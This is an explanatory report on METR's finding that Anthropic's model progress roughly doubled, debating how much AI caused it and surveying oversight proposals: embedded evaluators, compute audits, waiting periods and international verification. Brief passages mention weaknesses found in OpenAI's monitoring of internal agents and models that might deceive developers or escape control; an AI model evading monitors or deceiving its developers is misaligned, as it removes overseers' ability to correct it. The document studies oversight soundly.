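The estimates so far assume a constant holdback, which delays the evidence but doesn't change the slope. A growing holdback makes progress look slower. Suppose a lab gains 30 points in a year while its holdback grows from one month to seven. It releases that year's models over 18 months, so outsiders see a pace of 20 points a year. If the holdback grew by a month every month, outsiders would see 15 points a year, and the public data wouldn't show the doubling from 15 to 30.

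## What did outside investigators find inside Anthropic, and was AI the cause?

Outsiders relying on public scores would probably need 10 to 18 months to detect that a lab's pace of progress had doubled. METR had better evidence for its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, because the company gave it internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the change. The evidence for the faster pace is fairly good, but the cause is harder to establish, partly because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about it.

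### Eleven weeks of access

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly half a person-year. They interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own description, quoted by Mowshowitz, also lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

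METR called this access "unprecedented", but Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but probably had to rely on Anthropic for many of them.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. That gives it a reason to be gentle with Anthropic, though not an obvious reason to exaggerate the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that confirmation bias shaped their findings.

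### Twice the earlier pace

According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

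The arrival of reasoning models doesn't easily explain this doubling. An acceleration roughly coincided with their arrival, and Epoch AI dates it to April 2024. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so nearly all of the baseline already reflects that faster pace.

The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean Anthropic has barely sped up. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest models the hardest to score.

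The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. For example, if the AECI showed a rise from 15 to 28.5 points a year, that would be an acceleration of 1.9, but if Anthropic had really been gaining 20 points a year before, the acceleration would be only 1.4. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do. Other labs' scores would then exaggerate how fast the frontier used to advance, and 1.4 would be too low. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

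### What Anthropic removed

METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It had seen important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The missing estimates of algorithmic progress are a particular loss because they are probably close to a measurement of capability at fixed training compute, the best single signal for separating faster research from ordinary scaling. Without them, outsiders can see from the AECI trend that the models are improving faster, but they have to rely on METR's explanation of why. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

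### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate.

The 80% is a current figure and doesn't apply to the whole year. METR thinks that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025, and that AI has since become the main reason the pace remains high, so AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025 is probably lower. The main cause can change like this because improvements get harder to find. A new training method might speed up progress for a few months, but the pace would then fall back unless something else kept it up.

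METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing quickly during the baseline period, so it could only explain a faster pace if it had started to grow faster still. The increase would have had to be enormous. If training compute used to account for a third of progress, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates, that third would have to become four times as large to double the total:

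2/3 + 1/3 × 4 = 2

A lab whose training compute had been tripling every year would need to multiply it by 3⁴ = 81 in a single year. METR had figures for training compute in each area of Anthropic's work and would almost certainly have noticed such an increase.

AI could have caused most of the acceleration without doing research on its own. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So for now, AI's effect must come mainly from making people more productive.

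Some public evidence supports this. Kwa (2026) estimated from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had at least doubled what its researchers get done. METR has also begun to measure how much newer models help people outside Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

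Both groups used AI, so the pilot avoided the problem that damaged METR's earlier trials, in which developers refused to work without it. But this also means the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, rather than the total gain from AI. It also used a single task with a clear score, the kind of work that suits AI best. The pilot is good evidence that better models can speed up research work, but it can't confirm the figure of 80%.

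### Faster researchers need more compute

METR's statement about training compute leaves out much of the computing power that goes into a model. Denain and Wu explain in an analysis for Epoch AI that before the final training run, companies spend compute on experiments of various sizes, on generating data, and on models they never release. If Anthropic greatly increased its experiment compute, its research could have sped up without any change in the growth of training compute.

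In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that we should expect this. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, which gives their lab a strong reason to buy more compute. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. The value of a little more compute depends on how much labour there is to use it. With K times the labour, extra compute becomes more valuable, and it stays more valuable until the lab has K times the compute as well. If compute costs the same however much the lab buys, and each additional unit of progress is worth as much as the last, the lab should therefore multiply its experiment compute by K. Progress then speeds up by:

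K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

If K is 2 and compute doesn't change, research becomes 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. If compute also doubles, research becomes twice as fast. Measured by the exponents, AI accounts for 55% of the doubling and compute for 45%.

Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI:

AI: 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44

experiment compute: 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36

AI's share of the acceleration falls to 44%, compute gets 36%, and the remaining 20% comes from whatever other causes METR had in mind.

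Some of the interviews fit this account. An AI-written summary of the post, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), quotes one Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, but Tadepalli argues that this is because Anthropic can buy more compute.

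Tadepalli's account also requires a much smaller increase in researcher productivity. METR's figures imply that AI made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). By Greenblatt's formulas, this requires software to improve 2.1 times as fast. AI would have to make researchers 3.9 times as productive if experiment compute only followed its old trend, but 2.1 times would be enough if compute rose along with their productivity. The lower figure is well within Kwa's range for spring 2026, while the higher one is above it. Anthropic's code output is therefore easier to reconcile with METR's result if the company increased its experiment compute faster than the old trend.

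### When METR's 80% would survive

The calculation assumes that Anthropic could buy as much extra compute as it wanted at a constant cost. This is probably false, as Tadepalli concedes. Extra compute for experiments has to come from new chips, or from machines that are training models or serving paying customers. The more compute a lab diverts from those machines, the more valuable the work it has to give up.

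We can add this to the model. Suppose each doubling of experiment compute multiplies the cost of getting more by 2^e. The lab then stops buying sooner, and the split changes to:

AI's share of the part that AI and compute explain = (0.55 + e) ÷ (1 + e)

The table gives the results when AI doubles researchers' productivity.

| Cost of more compute after each doubling | Experiment compute the lab would use | AI's share if compute explains all the rest | AI's share if 20% has other causes |
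|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 2 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 times | 1.66 times | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 1.40 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.28 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.23 times | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli's claim that AI accounts for less than half is fragile. It fails if each doubling of compute makes the next unit just 15% more expensive. It also depends on reserving 20% for other causes, because AI's share would otherwise be 55% even at a constant cost.

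For METR's 80% to hold, costs would have to rise much more steeply, by a factor of about 2.5 with every doubling, and experiment compute would have to account for everything that METR did not credit to AI. If labour and compute are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, compute gets more of the credit. AI's share then stays below 75% even if costs rise fourfold with every doubling, according to Barlark. The researcher who was waiting only for ideas and compute may have been describing something like this situation.

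Anthropic might also have been slow to move its compute. If AI doubled researchers' productivity and the company increased experiment compute by only about a quarter instead of doubling it, the split would again be 80 to 20. That is less than a third of the optimal adjustment in the model, after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since how to divide compute is among a frontier lab's most important decisions. But a lab that wants to move compute can still be held up by waits for chips or by customer contracts it can't break.

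METR's figure could also be right if labour mattered far more than Greenblatt's exponents suggest. Tadepalli considers a 90-to-10 split between labour and compute but finds it implausible, because AI companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff. If a company's budget reflects how much each input adds, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. However, the data for Anthropic itself are limited, because Epoch AI couldn't separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses.

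Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its experiment compute grew, and that figure would do more to settle the argument than a better model. The closest public figure comes from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. Fourfold annual growth leaves plenty of room for more experiments, but a steady rate doesn't explain an acceleration any more than steady growth in training compute does. For Tadepalli to be right, experiment compute must have grown faster than before, either because total spending growth sped up or because research took a larger share of spending, and the spending figures show neither.

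### Does compute bought because of AI count as AI's effect?

METR and Tadepalli may agree more than it appears from their numbers. Tadepalli charitably reads METR as crediting AI with the effect of the additional compute, because the compute was only worth buying once AI had made researchers more productive.

Whether that is right depends on what we imagine changing. The lab whose researchers and experiment compute have both doubled does research twice as fast. If it lost its AI tools but kept the extra compute, research would go 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast as before the doubling. If it also gave up the extra compute because it no longer had enough ideas to test, research would return to its original speed. AI would then have caused the whole acceleration, in the sense that none of it would have happened without AI. But if the lab kept its AI and lost only the extra compute, research would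 go 1.46 times as fast as before, so more than half of the gain also depended on that compute.

It makes sense to count the additional compute as AI's effect when forecasting how fast Anthropic will advance while it can still buy chips, because better AI will keep giving the company reasons to buy more. But regulators need to count AI and the additional compute separately. Tadepalli argues that the importance of R&D compute strengthens the case for rules that restrict it. In this example, capping compute at its old level would remove just over half of the gain.

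The distinction also matters for whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Forethought's Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately towards progress accelerating from there to superintelligence. If part of Anthropic's speed-up came from additional experiment compute, the speed-up is weaker evidence about what would happen without additional compute.

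The compute that runs AI agents is hard to put in either category, because a lab that starts ten thousand more agents has bought both compute and research labour. It seems reasonable to count this compute as AI's contribution, and only the compute that runs the agents' experiments as a separate input.

The apparent size of AI's effect depends on the accounting method. The table applies both shares to METR's central estimate and to the figures that would not have surprised METR.

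| Overall acceleration | Part due to AI at 80% | Part due to AI at 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times | 1.12 times |
| 2 times | 1.74 times | 1.36 times |
| 3 times | 2.41 times | 1.62 times |

The estimate from Anthropic's code output, that AI had made overall progress about a third to a half faster by the spring, held experiment compute fixed. The comparable METR figure is therefore the central one in the 44% column, 1.36. The two agree well, although METR's estimate is for a later period, when the models were better.

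### How the findings moved the forecasters

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubled pace and a plausible case that AI caused a substantial part of the increase. She called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Her conclusion about the pace is reasonable but not certain, since the AECI estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling and its interval extends much lower. Tadepalli's objection does not necessarily undermine her conclusion, because even 44% of a doubling is arguably a substantial part.

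Several forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of at most 1.3 times for the year. In April he wrote for Redwood Research that a fourfold researcher uplift at Anthropic was very unlikely, and that believing in one would radically shorten his estimate of the time left until powerful AI. METR's figures imply an almost fourfold uplift if experiment compute did not rise faster than before. Davidson wrote that AI was causing a much larger speed-up than he had realised or expected.

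The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's numbers that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid AI progress. The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

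The new forecasts are no more reliable than the figure of 1.7, which depends on METR's uncertain 80%. If the right number for AI's own contribution is 1.36, reality is not nearly as far ahead of the scenario, though 1.7 is still reasonable for a forecast in which labs keep adding compute. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

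Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI leads. In that extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. This evidence is separate from the AECI, but it relies on Anthropic's ratings of its own work and assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the easier ones were.

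### What it means for other labs

METR measured progress on tasks with clear instructions and answers, and says the link to broader real-world abilities is uncertain. It also studied only Anthropic. The figure of 1.4 for all developers includes Anthropic's own models, so it is not an estimate of how much Anthropic's rivals have accelerated. OpenAI could have sped up as much as Anthropic or hardly at all.

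AI is probably speeding up research at other leading labs too. In METR's tests earlier in 2026, agents were doing significant engineering work at Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers now run agents for more hours than they work themselves. Any lab can also use its rivals' public models for some of its work.

The size of the effect may still differ widely between labs. If Tadepalli is right, it depends on how much experiment compute a lab can add. If two labs used equally good agents and doubled their researchers' productivity, the one that also doubled its experiment compute would advance twice as fast as before, while the one that could add no compute would advance only 1.46 times as fast. A lab short of chips would then fall further behind even if its AI were just as good.

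## What would let outsiders check these claims?

Anthropic could settle much of the dispute over METR's 80% figure by letting outsiders confirm how fast its experiment compute grew. Labs also have records that would answer many of the other open questions about leads and automation. Outsiders could get those answers in five main ways.

| Method | What it shows about leads | What it shows about automation | What it misses | Who objects |
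|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | When staff first used each model | How staff and agents divide the work | Whatever the lab withholds or redacts | Labs guarding secrets; critics who doubt the evaluators' independence |
| Standard metrics on fixed dates | First-use dates, if labs must report them | Trends that outsiders can compare across labs | Changes between reports | Labs that fear helping rivals |
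| Tests of internal models | How far they are ahead of public models | Whether they can do research tasks | Whether the lab uses them for research | Labs that fear delays and leaks |
| Records of compute use | Little directly | How much compute goes to agents and experiments | Who chose the experiments | Labs that treat compute data as a trade secret |
| Protected channels for staff | Hidden models and false dates | Practices that official figures leave out | Whatever nobody reports | Labs that fear leaks |

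### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have also pledged to work with outside evaluators or auditors.

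What evaluators can establish depends on their terms of access, especially whether they get raw data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models wrote. To check claims about automation, evaluators would need compute logs and records of what agents did. Employee-like access may not include these, since an ordinary employee may not be able to see how the company splits its compute. METR planned to check one such split, but Anthropic dropped the check.

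An evaluator's right to publish is less useful if the company it evaluates controls redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove sensitive findings, however, so in November METR was free to publish its conclusions, but without most of the evidence behind them. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A better arrangement would let a regulator read the full version and overrule redactions that remove more than necessary.

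Evaluators may judge a company leniently if it pays them. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this isn't enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

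Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but unlike a bank, a lab can send them away. METR has still provided useful facts, including the unwelcome one that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold by July. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's proposed legislation would reduce the dependence on a company's goodwill by having an outside system rate evaluators and assign them to labs. This is meant to stop labs from choosing a lenient evaluator.

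Evaluators also need to return to check whether the problems they found have been fixed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in how it monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### The same numbers from every lab

The date when staff first used each model would be the most useful figure for measuring leads, and one of the easiest to report. In the earlier example, uncertainty about two labs' holdbacks left lab A's true lead anywhere from zero to six months. Reporting both dates would reduce that range to a single figure. An evaluator at only one of the labs could supply only one of the dates.

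For automation, Chan and colleagues recommend that labs start with measures that are fairly easy to collect, such as headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending. They suggest that labs report the more sensitive measures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. METR had already asked the US government in 2025 to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research.

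Fixed reporting dates would stop a company from publishing only when the figures suit it, but the dates would have to be close together. Anthropic's June proposal calls for a risk report at least every six months, but Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it in that time. With reports six months apart, outsiders might not have learned of the rise until it was over.

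Tests of internal models would check the capability behind these numbers. For risks from misalignment, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual practice of assessing each model when it goes public. Regular tests would also help estimate leads, because they would cover models that a company does not plan to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. If the tests were quarterly, staff could use a new model for almost three months before it was tested. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months.

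Compute records would help most in separating AI's contribution from that of extra experiments. An auditor can start by comparing the lab's recorded use with its total capacity. A million chips running for 30 days provide 720 million chip-hours, so if the records for training, experiments, agents and customers add up to 600 million, the lab has to account for the other 120 million, perhaps partly by showing that some chips were idle or broken. The auditor would then inspect a random sample of jobs to see whether the lab had labelled them honestly. Even perfect records wouldn't show whether a person or an AI had thought of an experiment.

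Staff can reveal what the lab left out of its records. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that much stronger whistleblower protections are needed to assure the public that labs follow their own policies, and asks labs to disclose how they decide to scale up models and how they manage the risks of using them internally. An explicit right to answer an evaluator's questions would also help. Without one, a researcher has to guess whether speaking frankly breaks the company's rules, which was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

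### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, but the public can't see these summaries. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and these duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

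SB 53 mostly doesn't cover research automation. It defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as mass casualties or a model escaping its developer's control, so a lab could double its pace of research without reporting it if it judged those outcomes no more likely. The law's special whistleblower protections cover staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so they may not cover a researcher who trains models and sees the pace double. Usefully, though, a company that removes something from a document the law requires must describe and justify the removal as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years.

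New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents rather than 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, they will learn about research automation only where the framework covers it.

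The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, and the Commission can demand documents or test the model. The voluntary code of practice for these developers lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. However, the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

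Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would add regular risk reports and outside evaluators to what California and New York require. Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would also make developers accountable to the government. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted to go further than President Trump's executive order by requiring tests for several dangers, including automated R&D. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's proposal, made eight days before Anthropic's, gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risks, set thresholds or assess companies.

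Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies with the legal authority that METR lacks, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but that would be too late to catch a model that had already spent months helping to build its successor.

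*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, three of which are risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, which would fill the main gap in the current rules. The government could block internal use as well as releases.

The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents under existing law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Investigators could compare a company's public statements with its internal records. But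 this investigation concerns safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so it may never cover the pace of research, and the public may see little of what the agency collects.

### A waiting period, and how a lab could break it

Amodei's fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier models, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

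The wait would gain less time than its supporters might hope, because labs would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026) projects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, assuming that it covered every small improvement. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

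Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If about six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

A lab could get round the rule without openly breaking it. Suppose the regulator makes a lab wait whenever a model gains at least five points on some index. A lab that improves its internal model by four points a month would never have to wait. To prevent this, the regulator could compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so the second four-point gain would count as eight. A lab could also use early versions of a model in research if the wait begins only when training ends. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview before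 the model was finished.

Anthropic's promise covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so whether a use breaks the promise depends partly on intent. Using the new model to test its own safety is presumably allowed, but it's harder to classify repairs the model makes to software that both safety and capabilities teams rely on. A lab could also have the new model write training data for an older model that does the research.

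Public scores respond far too slowly to reveal a breach. An embedded evaluator with access to logs would have a much better chance. If one in every thousand of the new model's sessions broke the rule, the probability of finding at least one in a random sample of 3,000 would be:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

If only one session in ten thousand broke the rule, the evaluator would need to check about 30,000 sessions to be likely to find a breach. This calculation assumes that the logs are complete and that the evaluator recognises any breach they see, so reports from staff would still be valuable.

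Patel would amend Amodei's rule so that the wait lasts at least 90 days and starts only when the model is released to the public. Everyone could then see the release date, and independent testers would have measured each model by the time it started to build the next one. A lab could still keep a model private for a long time, but could no longer use it to advance its research. The amendment would therefore make leads between public models more informative, as well as slowing labs down.

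Patel's proposal would still need inspectors, because a lab might release a weaker version of a model than the one its researchers use. Patel would even allow public versions to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it. An evaluator could check that the two versions were the same by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each model's parameters. The fingerprints would still match if a separate filter blocked those requests. If the lab had trained the refusals into the public model, the fingerprints would differ, and the evaluator would have to compare the two versions' scores instead.

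Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a lab that doesn't trust its safeguards with the public shouldn't trust them with the more dangerous job of building a successor. This argument is persuasive for models that might deceive their developers or escape, but less so for misuse, because an obedient model could be safe with vetted researchers and dangerous with a stranger who wants to build a weapon. Patel would let labs take time to build safeguards before release, but under the amendment, a lab that can't make a model safe for the public can't use it for research.

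### Objections to disclosure

Labs object that published metrics would help their rivals. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR accepts that disclosure can leak competitive information, and suggests giving some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Publishing industry-wide totals wouldn't always hide each lab's figure. If only two labs reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Totals also can't show which lab is ahead.

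Confidential sharing also creates new targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. This risk is a good reason to let evaluators inspect the most sensitive records on the lab's own machines and take away only their conclusions. The risk doesn't justify keeping first-use dates secret, because those dates don't reveal a lab's methods.

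Another objection is that labs will manipulate whatever metric regulators watch, for example by having people approve decisions that AI really made. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, because each has different weaknesses. A lab that understated AI's role in decisions would also have to explain why its researchers now spend their days checking agents' work. METR acknowledges that disclosure rules may also discourage developers from looking for risks. If measurements were compulsory on fixed dates, developers could not choose to skip them.

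The worry that disclosing a lead could speed up a race has some theoretical support. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can improve their chances of winning by taking fewer safety precautions, and finds that the danger grows as the teams know more about one another's capabilities. But teams in that model can't agree to slow down, and real labs would need some idea of their relative positions to make such an agreement. Secrecy can also speed up a race. In the late 1950s, many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed otherwise. The worry applies most to publishing a live ranking of labs and much less to disclosing a lead to a regulator.

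American rules also don't bind Chinese labs. This matters more for waiting periods than for disclosure, because reporting a date takes almost no research time. If a wait delayed American labs by two months and had no effect on Chinese ones, a lead of four to eight months would shrink to between two and six. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills on chips and export controls for this purpose. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably an agreement with China.

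### What two countries could verify

The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each side would choose what to report, so limits on AI development would need a way to catch cheating.

Chips are the most promising thing to count, because frontier training needs many of them and few companies can make them. Satellite images can reveal large data centres, and inspectors could compare the chips inside with manufacturers' sales records. A chip could also help prove its location by replying to signals from trusted servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This would work only if nobody could copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

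Inspectors could also check what a large training run had produced. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same snapshots. This could expose a secret training run, but only on chips the inspectors knew about, so they would first need an accurate count of the chips.

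Telling research from customer use is much harder, because the same chips can do either with no visible change in power use. Network traffic gives a clue, because answers to customers have to leave the site, but much of what a model writes for a customer stays there. Suppose a site produces 100 trillion tokens a day and sends out 20 trillion. The other 80 trillion could be hidden reasoning behind customers' answers or research agents' work. A lab could also disguise its own research as a customer's by routing it through an affiliated company.

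To settle the question, inspectors would have to read logs of the agents' instructions and follow the experiments the agents started. Those logs contain trade secrets and customers' private data, which neither government would willingly show the other. The governments could instead assign separate buildings to research and customer service, and restrict the connections between them. Inspectors could then watch for experiments leaving the customer sites, though agents there could still work out ideas and send them to researchers as a few pages of text.

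Lifland would rather cap the compute that labs spend on AI research than block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities, as Amodei proposes. A cap on research compute can't work unless inspectors can tell research from other uses. A cap on total compute avoids this problem but would also restrict ordinary customers. Research caps are easier to enforce within one country, because a government can order its own companies to open their logs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's own long-term plan puts an international agreement first.
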